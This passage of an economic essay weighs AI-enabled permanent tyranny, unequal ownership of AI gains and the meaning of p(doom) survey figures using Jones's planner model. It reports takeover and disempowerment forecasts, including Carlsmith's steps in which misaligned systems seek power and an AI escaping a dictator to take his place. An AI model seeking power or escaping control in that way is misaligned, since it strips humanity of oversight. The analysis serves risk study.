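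MacAskill thinks a regime could reach permanence in stages, none of which needs a technology that guarantees power for ever. He calls this lock-in escape velocity. A government that is secure for 10 years uses them to secure the next 20, and those to secure the next 40. If it has a 10% chance of falling in each stage, it has a 48% chance of surviving seven stages, which last 1,270 years in total. If it had a 10% chance of falling in every decade instead, its chance of lasting that long would be about one in 650,000.

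Growth itself may help a regime last. Djuve and colleagues find that regimes break down less often in richer countries and when the economy is growing quickly. Part of the reason may be that stable regimes are better for growth. But if prosperity does protect rulers, the 10% growth in Jones's good outcome would also protect a bad government that was in power when it began.

### What could still bring such a regime down

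*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts the opposite, that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure. AI crosses borders easily, it may develop in ways its owners didn't intend, and secret police can't intimidate it into confessing. A regime that replaces its workers with machines also creates many idle, resentful citizens. These are real difficulties for a government that depends on systems it can't control. But an AI that escapes a dictator doesn't necessarily free the people he ruled, since it may take his place. And idle citizens have less power to bring down a government that needs neither their work nor their taxes.

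Internal conflict is a better reason to doubt that a ruler could become impossible to replace. Stalin killed many of his closest colleagues because he thought they might want his job, and AI copies of him would want it too. A ruler could avoid this by using loyal AIs that don't resemble him, but then he has to trust whoever builds them. AIs can't easily take over all the work of a dictator's inner circle, because somebody has to write and check their instructions.

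A ruler's death remains a weak point for a dictatorship until medicine can prevent it or an imitation of him can take his place. In *How Dictatorships Work*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018) found that a regime is especially likely to fall into crisis when a dictator who has concentrated great power in his own hands dies. That concentration of power prolongs military-led regimes while he is alive, but it shortens party-led ones.

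Drift is harder to judge. Error correction protects the text of a constitution, or the numbers that make up an AI, but it doesn't settle how they apply in situations nobody foresaw. In 2400, someone could ask a model saved in 2040 whether some new kind of being counts as a citizen, and its answer might depend on the wording of the question. The institution would then change even though its stored data stayed the same. MacAskill expects such unforeseen situations to become rarer as society runs out of things to invent, but that could take a very long time.

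Holden Karnofsky argued that AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years. In a later post on his blog Cold Takes, *Weak point in “most important century”*, he named this possibility, called lock-in, as one of the weakest points of his case and described his main treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* supplies much of the missing detail, but no experiment can show that an institution will last a million years.

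Most of this dispute doesn't matter to a planner with a 2% discount rate. For this planner, a regime that lasts a century causes 86% of the loss of a permanent one, and a regime with a 0.1% yearly chance of falling causes a loss of 48 years of D instead of 50. The loss would be much smaller only if rivals or internal quarrels ended the tyranny within a few decades, as they usually have in the past. At a discount rate of 0.1%, the same 0.1% chance halves the loss, from 1,000 years of D to 500, so planners who put great weight on the far future have more reason to care whether a regime would literally be permanent.

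### Good values, frozen too early

Locked-in rule can do harm without being cruel, because a future that avoids every disaster in the economists' models can still be only a small fraction as good as it might have been. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that improving the futures in which humanity survives deserves roughly as much priority as making survival more likely. He thinks improving those futures is the larger and more neglected task, though probably the harder one to make progress on.

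Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and surviving futures are on average 10% as good as the best possible one. The expected value is 8% of the best. Removing all risk of extinction raises it to 10%. Making surviving futures twice as good instead raises it to 16%.

MacAskill's argument is hard to reconcile with Jones's utility function. With γ = 2, an average American already gets 6 of a possible 7 points of utility a year, so a rich surviving society can't be worth only 10% of the best one unless the best one has vastly more people. To agree with MacAskill, a planner has to believe that the number of beings who could live well is enormous, or that things consumption doesn't measure, such as justice or the treatment of digital minds, matter greatly. Someone who thinks a free, comfortable and healthy life for everyone is already close to the best outcome can accept his reasoning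 about lock-in and still not worry much about locking in well-meant values.

Even without enormous populations, the duration formula gives a reason to worry about small permanent mistakes. At a 2% discount rate, a military regime that does 3 points of harm a year and has a 13% yearly chance of ending does 20 points of harm in total. A permanent mistake that does only 0.4 points of harm a year does the same total harm. At a 0.1% discount rate, the permanent mistake is about 17 times as bad as the regime.

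People who lock in such mistakes may mean well. The US Constitution of 1787 barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and barred amendments to that clause until the same date. Some delegates thought slavery was wrong but accepted the clause for the sake of the union. Because the protection expired, Congress could ban the trade from 1808. An AI that enforced the same protection with no expiry date would have kept it in force against the wishes of later majorities.

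MacAskill argues that the temptation to lock in good values will be strong, because leaving values open to change can look reckless to anyone who fears that fascists might take over later. Individuals could also lock in their own values. A believer who could edit her own mind might choose never to doubt her religion again, and friends might press her to do it as proof of loyalty. If older generations no longer die, or if they decide what the young will value, moral change could slow even without a dictator.

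MacAskill estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the expected variance in the value of the future, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. This estimate is a judgment, and it doesn't show whether the future will get better or worse. Narrowing the range of possible futures may leave their average value unchanged, and a planner who maximizes expected welfare cares only about the average. MacAskill has a stronger case about dictators. He thinks that people who get absolute power are more likely than others to be sadistic or psychopathic, and they needn't listen to anyone who disagrees with them, so a world with one ruler should be worse on average as well as less varied.

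Some lock-in is probably desirable. Germany's 1949 constitution forbids any amendment that affects human dignity or the basic principles of democracy, because its drafters had seen the previous republic collapse. Two countries might want AI systems to enforce a treaty that neither could break, if it prevented a war between them. In the four-state model, protections like these can lower b and x without moving society out of the open state, as long as they guarantee that people can replace their rulers and let people decide other questions.

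Even the German clause can be undone, since the same constitution allows Germans to adopt a new one. An AI-enforced ban on designing children to be obedient might be impossible to undo. It would protect later generations' freedom to revise their values, but only by permanently taking one decision away from them.

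## Who owns the gains in the prosperous outcome

A society can keep the power to replace its rulers and still divide its income very unequally. Jones's good outcome excludes such inequality because his formula uses the same consumption figure for every survivor in a given year. In his model, if AI makes the average person ten times richer, a cleaner who owns no part of any AI company also becomes ten times richer.

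The cutoffs change a lot if the planner divides people into owners of AI capital, who receive the gains, and non-owners, who don't. The figures for unequal gains below are new calculations, not Jones's, but they keep his single gamble with γ = 2 and his discount rate.

### When a tenth of people get the gains

If AI brings infinite consumption but no health gains, Jones's planner accepts an extinction risk of up to 7.1%. Suppose that only a tenth of people get the infinite consumption, and the other nine-tenths get the 2% growth they would have had without AI.

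1. A person on the status quo has a lifetime welfare total of 325. A person with infinite consumption has 350, the most that the utility function allows.
2. The average over everyone is 0.1 × 350 + 0.9 × 325 = 327.5.
3. The cutoff is 1 − 325/327.5, or about 0.8%.

Average consumption is infinite in both versions, but the planner now accepts only about a ninth of the risk.

Next, suppose that non-owners lose their jobs and their consumption falls permanently to half of today's level. A year of their lives is then worth 7 − 2 = 5, and a lifetime is worth 250. The average over everyone falls to 260, below the status quo's 325, so the planner rejects the AI even if it can't kill anybody. The planner would accept it at zero risk only if at least three-quarters of people were owners.

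The table shows milder losses. Non-owners' consumption grows at 2% a year in every column, after any initial fall.

| Share of people who get infinite consumption | Cutoff if the others lose nothing | If the others lose 10% | If the others lose half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 7.1% | – | – |
| 50% | 3.7% | 3.3% | 0% |
| 25% | 1.9% | 1.3% | Refuses the AI at any risk |
| 10% | 0.8% | 0% | Refuses the AI at any risk |
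| 1% | 0.08% | Refuses the AI at any risk | Refuses the AI at any risk |

With γ = 2, the planner refuses whenever the percentage that non-owners lose exceeds the percentage of people who are owners. For example, if a tenth of people are owners, even infinite wealth for them can't make up for an 11% pay cut for everyone else.

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, puts the American Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. The coefficient runs from 0 if everyone has the same to 1 if one person has everything. If a tenth of people owned everything in equal parts, it would be 0.9, which is higher than the figure for wealth but lower than the figure for shares.

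On the other hand, about 58% of Americans own at least some shares, and even a small part of an infinite gain is infinite. Counting all of them as owners raises the cutoff to 4.3%. That assumption is generous, because real gains will be finite and a few shares may not replace a lost salary.

These figures also assume that everyone starts with the same consumption. This makes the gamble look better than it is, because the likely owners are already rich and have less to gain. If the tenth of people who get the gains already consume three times the average, the cutoff falls from 0.8% to 0.26%. If everyone in that unequal society shared the gains from the same AI, the cutoff would be 8.5%.

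### Why the poor would gamble only for a share

Jones's first model and the single gamble both imply that poorer people should accept more AI risk. If the prosperous outcome brings infinite consumption, a planner acting for people who consume half the US average accepts a 14% risk of extinction, compared with 3.6% for people who consume twice the average.

People who will get none of the gains have no reason to accept any extinction risk, however poor they are. Among people who might get a share, poorer people need a smaller chance of one to justify the risk. At a 5% extinction risk, someone at average consumption should agree only if she has at least a 68% chance of being an owner, while someone at half the average needs a 32% chance. Poor people therefore have the strongest case for taking the gamble if they can count on a share, but they are the least likely to own one already. About a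 quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt.

### When wages stop following growth

Non-owners live mostly on wages, so their future depends on why labor has kept its share of income until now. Trammell and Patel explain that a third hammer adds little when a worker has only two hands, so as people accumulate tools, the return on tools falls and wages rise. The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that capital could easily replace labor and that inequality therefore tended to grow without limit. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, citing a review of 2,419 published estimates that found capital has not been a good replacement for labor in the United States.

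If machines no longer needed human labor, nearly all income would probably go to the people who own them. Each additional robot would add almost as much output as the one before, so owners could keep accumulating robots without driving down their own returns.

How AI affects wages depends on what work remains for people. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh rank tasks by complexity and let machines take over increasingly complex ones. If there is no limit to how complex useful work can be, a scenario that Nottingham's *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* describes as business as usual, slow enough automation always leaves something for people to do, and wages may rise forever. If there is a limit and machines reach it, wages collapse. Wages can also fall before then if automation displaces workers faster than the economy builds the capital to employ them.

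Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, separates bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. Energy production is bottleneck work, and he suggests that hospitality and even academic economics may be supplementary. In his model, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work. People can still earn money, because each hour they work frees some computing power for other uses, but nobody will pay them more than that computing power costs.

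This puts a ceiling on total wages while output keeps growing with the supply of computers. By the figures Restrepo cites, all human brains together still have at least 80,000 times the computing power of the world's computers, so labor's share of income could stay high for some time. He also cites an estimate that computers could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ operations a second, which would make the computing power of all human brains negligible by comparison.

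Restrepo finds that average wages end up higher than before AI, but workers could still be worse off than in Jones's status quo, where wages also rise. On Jones's scale, a worker whose pay doubles overnight and never rises again is as well off as one whose pay grows by 2% a year forever. If her pay instead jumps by half and then stays flat, she is worse off than with 2% growth, even though she always earns more than she did before AI. Restrepo's workers may do better than this if AI also speeds up science, which he models separately, because better technology could keep raising the value of their work.

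The economist Brian Albrecht doubts that labor's share of income will fall to zero. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he argues that this would require either machines that can perfectly replace people in everything or capital that grows faster than labor income forever. Capital can grow that way only if the return on a new machine always exceeds the return savers demand plus the share of their value that machines lose each year. Fast progress raises that loss by making old equipment obsolete sooner. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want 3%, the return has to stay above 33%, however many machines already exist. Otherwise accumulation stops, perhaps with capital taking 70% or 80% of income.

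Trammell and Patel expect interest rates in a fully automated economy to be many times higher than 5%, which would clear that hurdle, though nobody has evidence from such an economy. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi complains that economists in these debates often leave key assumptions unstated. One such assumption here is that people, not AI systems, will own the machines.

Whether labor's share reaches zero hardly matters to the planner, because total wages equal labor's share times output. If the share falls from 60% to 30% while output quadruples, total wages double. If it falls from 60% to 20% while output only doubles, they drop by a third. Jones has since co-written *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which models wages and unemployment as well as output. However, it covers only the years to 2030, and in its mildest scenario AI adds less than half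 a percentage point to growth by then.

### When inequality shrinks the gain itself

So far this section has treated the total gain as the same however people divide it. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a worst case in which extreme concentration prevents the growth take-off. Governments that fear falling behind their rivals exempt AI companies from ordinary rules. The companies buy up their suppliers and raise prices once customers cannot manage without their products. Elites who no longer need workers or soldiers lose their reasons to pay for public schools. People see little point in learning skills that machines already have, and young people have fewer successful adults to learn from. Human productivity falls, which is part of the reason AI overtakes people.

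Carvalho thinks the closest precedent for his scenario is the devastation of indigenous societies under colonial rule. He calls the scenario a tail risk, meaning an unlikely extreme, and gives no probability for it. He says cheap AI would weaken the first part of the scenario, the companies' market power, and that the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 made cheap AI more likely.

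Carvalho's claim about growth is the hardest to accept. In Restrepo's model, computers do all the essential work, so output would keep rising even if every human stopped learning. The outcome Carvalho describes is most plausible if AI is good enough to discourage people but not good enough to replace them, and he thinks existing systems could start some of the damage. His example of Go suggests that discouragement isn't inevitable. The champion Lee Sedol retired after losing to a machine in 2016, but other players studied the machine's moves and changed how people play, and in 2023 a human beat a top program by exploiting its weaknesses.

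Even a modest chance of failure matters if few people share the gains. Suppose that AI carries no extinction risk, and either brings infinite consumption or fails and leaves everyone with half the consumption they would otherwise have had each year. The planner accepts up to a 50% chance of failure if everybody shares the gains, but only up to 9% if a tenth of people get them. Carvalho expects failure to be more likely in the unequal case, which would make the problem worse.

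### How cheap sharing could be

One reply is that a society this rich could easily afford to look after everyone. Suppose AI raises total consumption by 10% a year, all the extra goes to a tenth of people, and the government taxes everyone's consumption at a fixed rate and divides the revenue equally among the whole population. The next table shows the results if the tax doesn't slow growth.

| Tax on consumption | Non-owner's consumption after 30 years (today = 1) | Highest extinction risk the planner accepts |
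|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 0.7% |
| 1% | 2.0 | 1.6% |
| 10% | 3.6 | 3.0% |
| 30% | 7.3 | 4.0% |
| 100% (equal shares) | 20 | 4.9% |

A 10% tax moves the planner's cutoff more than halfway from the unequal cutoff to Jones's original 4.9%. Even if the government wasted half the money, the cutoff would be 2.3%. The first few percent of tax account for most of the increase because non-owners are far from the utility ceiling, while owners soon get close to it.

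*Hedging the Singularity* (2026), by Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, models investors facing a sudden leap in AI. In its main example, the leap raises total consumption by 50% but halves the share that goes to ordinary households, so they consume 25% less than before. Households can protect themselves a little by buying shares in listed AI companies, but founders and early investors hold much of the AI wealth privately. A household that can't insure itself may try to block AI that would benefit society overall.

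AI agents wrote everything except the preface, in which Chen warns that the blocking result is correct as written only if one leaves out extinction risk. The basic point still holds without extinction, and the refusals in the first table follow the same logic, because non-owners can lose more than owners gain.

Government transfers would fix Chen's problem if they weren't too wasteful. Suppose total consumption before the leap is 1 unit, with 90% going to households and 10% to AI owners. Without transfers, households fall from 0.9 to 0.675 units and owners rise from 0.1 to 0.825. If half of all tax revenue is wasted, the government has to take 0.45 units from the owners to restore the households, which leaves the owners with almost four times what they started with. If 80% is wasted, it would need to take 1.125 units, which is more than the owners have. But if total consumption rose tenfold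 and households still lost 25%, the owners would have more than 9 units and could easily pay the 1.125. This is why Chen thinks explosive growth makes even very inefficient transfers workable.

A basic income funded by wage taxes shrinks as wages shrink. In the framework of Growiec and colleagues, nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of chips, robots and other capital. They compare taxes on robots, land, energy and much else, and conclude that the policies most likely to keep inequality down for good are giving everyone a stake in capital, which they call universal basic capital, and paying a basic income out of capital taxes.

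Albrecht objects that a capital tax may hurt the workers it is supposed to help. If savers require a minimum return after tax, they invest in fewer machines until the return before tax rises enough to meet it. Wages then fall, as long as workers still need machines to do their jobs. The more easily machines can replace workers, the more sharply firms cut back on capital and the more output falls. The argument is strong for the decades before full automation but weak afterwards, when wages are a tiny part of income.

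A tax on consumption avoids much of the problem. In a note added in January 2026, Trammell and Patel say that in an economy where growth comes from capital alone, a flat consumption tax paid out in equal amounts creates no inefficiency, because it favors neither spending now nor spending later. Ownership would still become ever more concentrated, which should concern anyone who worries about the power that comes with it. Jones's formula leaves out this concern because it counts only consumption.

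### Whether owners would agree to share

Trammell and Patel think redistribution should become easier as long as democracy lasts. Governments let people keep much of their earnings to encourage hard work, and that reason disappears when machines do the work. Voters also tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than a salary.

Trammell and Patel think the main obstacle to taxing capital is that it can move. Factories today need skilled workers nearby, but robot factories could go almost anywhere. If a country raises its tax and investors put all new money elsewhere, they will have twice as much capital in the low-tax country after around a decade at a 5% return, or after a year at a 100% return. A country that attracted most of the world's capital might soon be too strong for the others to punish, so Trammell and Patel want a global tax, though they admit that their hope for one is tenuous.

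A country without its own AI industry would face this problem from the start. Growiec and colleagues point out that domestic inequality is the same whether foreigners or autonomous AI systems take the profits. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, but an extinction risk from an American AI also falls on the other 96%. Poor countries have been catching up by using imported equipment to make their workers more productive, and Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up to slow or end once labor is no longer scarce.

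Carvalho is more pessimistic about politics within a country. Western governments built welfare states partly because they feared revolution, and he sees no reason for elites to support a basic income once they can replace both workers and soldiers. Income tax revenue would also fall just as more people needed help, so the government would have to bargain with AI companies for money, and the companies would gain a say in how it was spent. If AI also made the owners' power hard to remove, they could refuse to share the gains for a very long time.

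Trammell and Patel suggest that ordinary people might keep some power by being able to cause destruction, even if nobody needs their work. They compare this to the gym, which keeps people fit now that their jobs don't. They hope people will have just enough of this power to get a say in laws and budgets. But the same ability could cause the disasters that make AI dangerous, and a threat to release a virus is a much worse guarantee of an income than a job.

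Universal basic capital has an advantage over a basic income because people could receive their shares before the owners became powerful enough to refuse. They would still need the law to protect those shares, and they could lose them by spending too fast. In an economy without wages, nobody could earn the money back, so Trammell and Patel suggest that governments might have to limit how quickly people spend their capital.

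The planner's decision then depends on how likely the owners are to share the gains. Suppose they either share infinite consumption with everyone or keep it for a tenth of the population and leave the rest at half of today's consumption. The planner accepts an AI with no extinction risk only if the probability of sharing is at least 72%, or at least 91% if the extinction risk is 5%.

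## Which events the probability estimates cover

Almost no forecasts exist of whether owners will share their gains, but AI researchers have published many estimates of the chance that AI ends in disaster. Economists compare their own cutoffs with these p(doom) figures. Growiec and Prettner note that p(doom) usually refers to human extinction within this century, but many of the people who gave the figures were estimating the chance of a different event.

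### The most quoted survey question

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. Its best-known question is about the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (quoted in full in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). In 2023, AI Impacts gave some respondents that question and gave others one of two variations. The answers below are from that round, which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes.

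| Version of the question (2023) | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 10% | 19.4% |

Depending on the version of the question, between 41% and 51% of respondents put the probability at 10% or more. The third version covers a narrower event than the first, because losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could cause a disaster, yet its median is twice as high. Different researchers answered the two versions, so no respondent contradicted themselves, but a modeler who uses the third version assumes a higher probability for a smaller set of outcomes.

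AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to the Hungarian press account *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026), the median answer to the general question had risen from 5% to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. The pooled mean for all three versions of the question was 18.2%. About half of the researchers gave at least 10%, and about a quarter gave at least 25%. Only a tenth of the people invited replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less.

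In January 2024, headlines about the earlier round reported a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts. The headlines left out the second half of the question. Economists also leave it out when they compare such an answer with a cutoff for the chance that everyone dies.

### Splitting a 10% answer

Suppose a researcher answers 10%, meaning a 5% chance that everyone dies and a 5% chance that people live on under rulers or machines they can't remove. The remaining 90% covers every other outcome. A modeler who copies the 10% into Jones's single gamble enters a 10% chance that everyone dies and a 90% chance that everyone prospers.

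With γ = 2, Jones's planner accepts an average loss of up to 4.9% of the value of prosperity. The next table shows the loss the answer implies for different values of the survivors' lives. The last column shows the loss for a 5% answer, the median in 2023.

| Value of the survivors' future (prosperity = 1, extinction = 0) | Loss implied by a 10% answer | Loss implied by a 5% answer |
|---|---|---|
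| 0 (the modeler's reading) | 10% | 5% |
| 0.95 (as good as the status quo) | 5.2% | 2.6% |
| 0.5 | 7.5% | 3.8% |
| −1 | 15% | 7.5% |

At 10%, the planner refuses in every row, so the misreading misstates the loss but still leads to the right decision. At 5%, the planner narrowly refuses on the modeler's reading, but goes ahead if the survivors' future is worth even a twentieth as much as prosperity. If that future is worse than death, the planner refuses by a wide margin.

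The modeler's best defense is the word "similarly", which limited the AI Impacts question to disempowerment as permanent and severe as extinction. A respondent who took that literally would leave out any future in which people live tolerable lives, and the modeler would then be right to use a value near zero. But respondents may have thought that losing control forever was severe enough to count, however people lived, and AI Impacts didn't ask them to split their answers.

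Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, published such a split in a 2023 post, *My views on "doom"*. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% and the chance that most humans die because of one at 11%, so in his view about half of takeovers would leave most people alive, as in the example. He also gave a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and a 20% chance that most humans die in that period. Any of these four numbers could be reported as his p(doom), but none of them is the probability of extinction.

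The press has also confused loss of control with extinction. In September 2026, Christiano warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Chivers (2026) reported this under the title *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*.

### The bad futures outside the answer

A two-outcome model that takes its 10% chance of extinction from a survey also treats the other 90% as prosperity, which the surveyed researchers did not say. AI Impacts asked them separately how much concern certain scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. Portfolio reports that in 2024 roughly 70% thought authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern, and about as many thought the same of AI worsening inequality. According to DailyAI, both shares were above 70% in 2023. In 2024, 46% had that level of concern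 about a powerful AI with badly set goals, the usual cause of extinction in the economists' models.

These percentages are the shares of researchers who are worried, so a modeler can't use them as probabilities. Seventy percent of researchers might be very concerned about a tyranny that each of them thinks has a 3% chance of happening. The scenarios also don't have to be permanent. Still, the percentages show that many researchers who give a 5% or 10% chance of doom would not describe all the remaining futures as prosperous.

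Another question in the same surveys comes closer to what a model needs. Respondents divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, AI that does every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2016, as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports, the median answers were

- 20% for extremely good,
- 25% for good on balance,
- 20% for neutral,
- 10% for bad on balance,
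- 5% for extremely bad, with human extinction as the example.

Medians of separate answers need not add up to 100%. A two-outcome model counts the 5% as extinction and everything else as prosperity, including the 10% for futures that are bad on balance. If those futures were worth half as much as prosperity, they alone would be equivalent to five percentage points of extinction risk, slightly more than Jones's planner can accept. If they were worth 90% as much, they would be equivalent to only one point. The category is not defined in a way that settles which value is right.

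### Deadlines and conditions

Public warnings from inside the AI companies mostly refer to extinction, but they cover different periods. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, estimated a greater than 10% chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade. The summary above the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changes this to "this decade", which shortens the period from ten years to about four.

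*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports two more estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk at about 50%, though the cited statement gives no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

Jones's first model uses a risk per year, so only estimates with a deadline can be used in it. If the danger is spread evenly, 10% over a decade is about 1% a year, and 70% over three years is about 33% a year. Jones's planner never switches the AI on if the yearly risk is above 1.7%, or about 15% over a decade. Hubinger's "greater than 10%" could therefore be above or below this threshold.

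Williams stated the condition on his estimate, but most people leave theirs unstated. The economists' cutoffs assume that society goes ahead with AI, while a general forecast also includes the possibility that AI never arrives. If someone gives a 10% chance of doom this century and a 50% chance that transformative AI arrives, and only such AI could cause doom, then their estimate implies a 20% chance of doom if it arrives. Growiec and Prettner distinguish the conditional figure by writing it as p(doom|TAI).

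A single word can also make an estimate conditional. When researchers adapted the AI Impacts question for the audience of a public event at Harvard, they added "unimpeded" in parentheses, and the mean answer before the event was 50.5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap between this figure and the AI Impacts result to several differences, including that the audience chose to attend.

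### Mass death and extinction as separate questions

The Forecasting Research Institute avoided some of these problems in a tournament it ran in 2022. It defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the world's population below 5,000. The participants included specialists in each danger and superforecasters, people with an excellent record on ordinary forecasting questions. These are their median estimates for AI by 2100.

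| | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe divided by extinction | 4 | 5.6 |

Both groups thought that an AI disaster on this scale would most likely leave survivors. If a modeler entered the experts' 12% as the chance that everyone dies, Jones's planner would not go ahead, but at 3% the planner would.

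Neither definition includes disempowerment. A world of eight billion healthy people with no say in anything would not count as a catastrophe, so a modeler who enters the 3% treats that world as prosperity. An AI Impacts respondent might count the same world as doom. The tournament's 3% and the 2023 survey's 5% therefore differ in whether they cover the outcome that many writers on AI risk consider most likely.

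Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) updates the institute's catastrophe figure with forecasts from a panel of AI experts in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and 10% if it is so rapid that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert also gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage.

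The published summary gives no new figure for extinction. If the total risk were still four times the risk of extinction, as in the tournament experts' estimates, the 10% would consist of a 2.5% chance of extinction and a 7.5% chance of disasters with survivors. Jones's planner would accept that mixture as long as the smaller disasters killed less than about 32% of people on average and did the survivors no further harm. This is only a rough guide, because the ratio comes from different experts four years earlier.

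Jones's status quo has no risk of catastrophe, but the experts estimate a 2% risk from AI alone even if progress is slow. A modeler comparing rapid progress with slow progress should therefore use the difference between the two risks, about 8 percentage points, rather than the full 10%.

### Disempowerment and tyranny by themselves

Joe Carlsmith made the best-known attempt to put a number on disempowerment itself in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, where he multiplied his probabilities for six steps:

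1. it becomes possible to build the relevant kind of AI by 2070 (65%),
2. there are strong incentives to build it (80%),
3. aligned systems are much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones (40%),
4. some misaligned systems seek power in ways that do great damage (65%),
5. this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%),
6. the loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

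The first five steps in Joseph Carlsmith's "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?" give a 5.4% chance that humanity is permanently disempowered. The sixth, whether this would be an existential catastrophe, reduces the estimate to 5.1%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The fifth step is the useful one for a growth model because it covers permanent disempowerment whether or not people die.

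*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* separates the events further, but gives no probabilities. Its three endpoints (extinction, irreversible collapse of civilization and permanent disempowerment) can overlap, so anyone who assigns probabilities to them needs to account for the overlap. If a forecaster gave 4% to extinction, 3% to collapse and 6% to disempowerment, the chance of at least one would be 13% if the events never coincide and 6% if the first two are both cases of the third. Chin treats sudden and gradual loss of control as two separate risks, also without giving probabilities.

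One recent forecast comes close to covering tyranny. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how many of the world's ten largest economies will count as authoritarian in 2040 on the Economist Intelligence Unit's index. China and Russia do now. Under rapid AI progress, the median expert gave about a 25% chance that at least two more would join them, and a 5% chance of at least three.

That forecast doesn't specify how many people would be affected. If the two countries were Canada and Italy, they would hold about 1% of humanity, and if they were India and the United States, more than a fifth. It also doesn't specify how the governments would come to power or how long they would last. An elected party that slowly dismantled the courts would count, as would an AI-enabled coup, even if voters removed the government in 2045.

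IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) reports that a panel of 272 experts, organized by two groups at MIT, rated the centralization of power directly. They judged it more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, even with cost-effective countermeasures, and judged the same of inequality and unemployment. The study defines a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Hurricane Katrina passed the financial threshold in 2005. These figures are therefore compatible with almost any probability of a lasting dictatorship.

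Many specialists also worry about concentrated power. It was among the concerns that 25 leading researchers raised most often in interviews for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), but interviews of this kind don't produce a probability.

None of these surveys, panels and papers estimates the yearly chance that a government AI helped into power would fall, and the total harm a regime does depends on that chance. To use the 25%, a modeler would need that estimate, the share of humanity under the new regimes, and the harm they do to each person. If the new regimes ruled a tenth of humanity, each subject lost half the value of prosperity, and the regimes had a one-in-five chance of being permanent, the 25% would lower the tolerable extinction risk by 0.25 percentage points, not counting the harm from regimes that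 end. If they ruled everyone and were certain to last, with the same loss per person, the reduction would be 12.5 percentage points.

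## How policy advice changes when several bad outcomes are modelled

No survey gives separate probabilities for unequal gains, disempowerment, tyranny and extinction, so a calculation that includes all four has to use made-up numbers. It can still show which advice depends on the extra outcomes. The probabilities below are illustrative, and the calculations are new unless credited to Jones.

### Five outcomes in one calculation

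Take Jones's single gamble with γ = 2 and suppose that a successful AI brings infinite consumption. Prosperity for everyone scores 1 and extinction scores 0. The status quo scores 0.929, which is its lifetime total of 325 divided by the ceiling of 350. The other three outcomes take their values from the earlier treatment of ownership, control and permanence:

- With concentrated gains, a tenth of people get infinite consumption and the rest keep their 2% growth.
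- With rich disempowerment, everyone gets infinite consumption, but losing control for good costs each person one point of utility a year, as much as halving an average American's consumption today.
- Under permanent tyranny, a year of life scores 3 instead of 7.

| Outcome | Value | Probability | Value × probability | Loss compared with prosperity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared prosperity | 1 | 60% | 0.600 | 0 |
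| Concentrated gains | 0.936 | 20% | 0.187 | 0.013 |
| Rich disempowerment | 0.857 | 10% | 0.086 | 0.014 |
| Permanent tyranny | 0.43 | 5% | 0.021 | 0.029 |
| Extinction | 0 | 5% | 0 | 0.050 |
| Total | | 100% | 0.894 | 0.106 |

The total of 0.894 is below the status quo's 0.929, so the planner rejects the AI. If the model kept the 5% extinction risk but counted every other outcome as prosperity, the total would be 0.95 and the planner would accept the AI.

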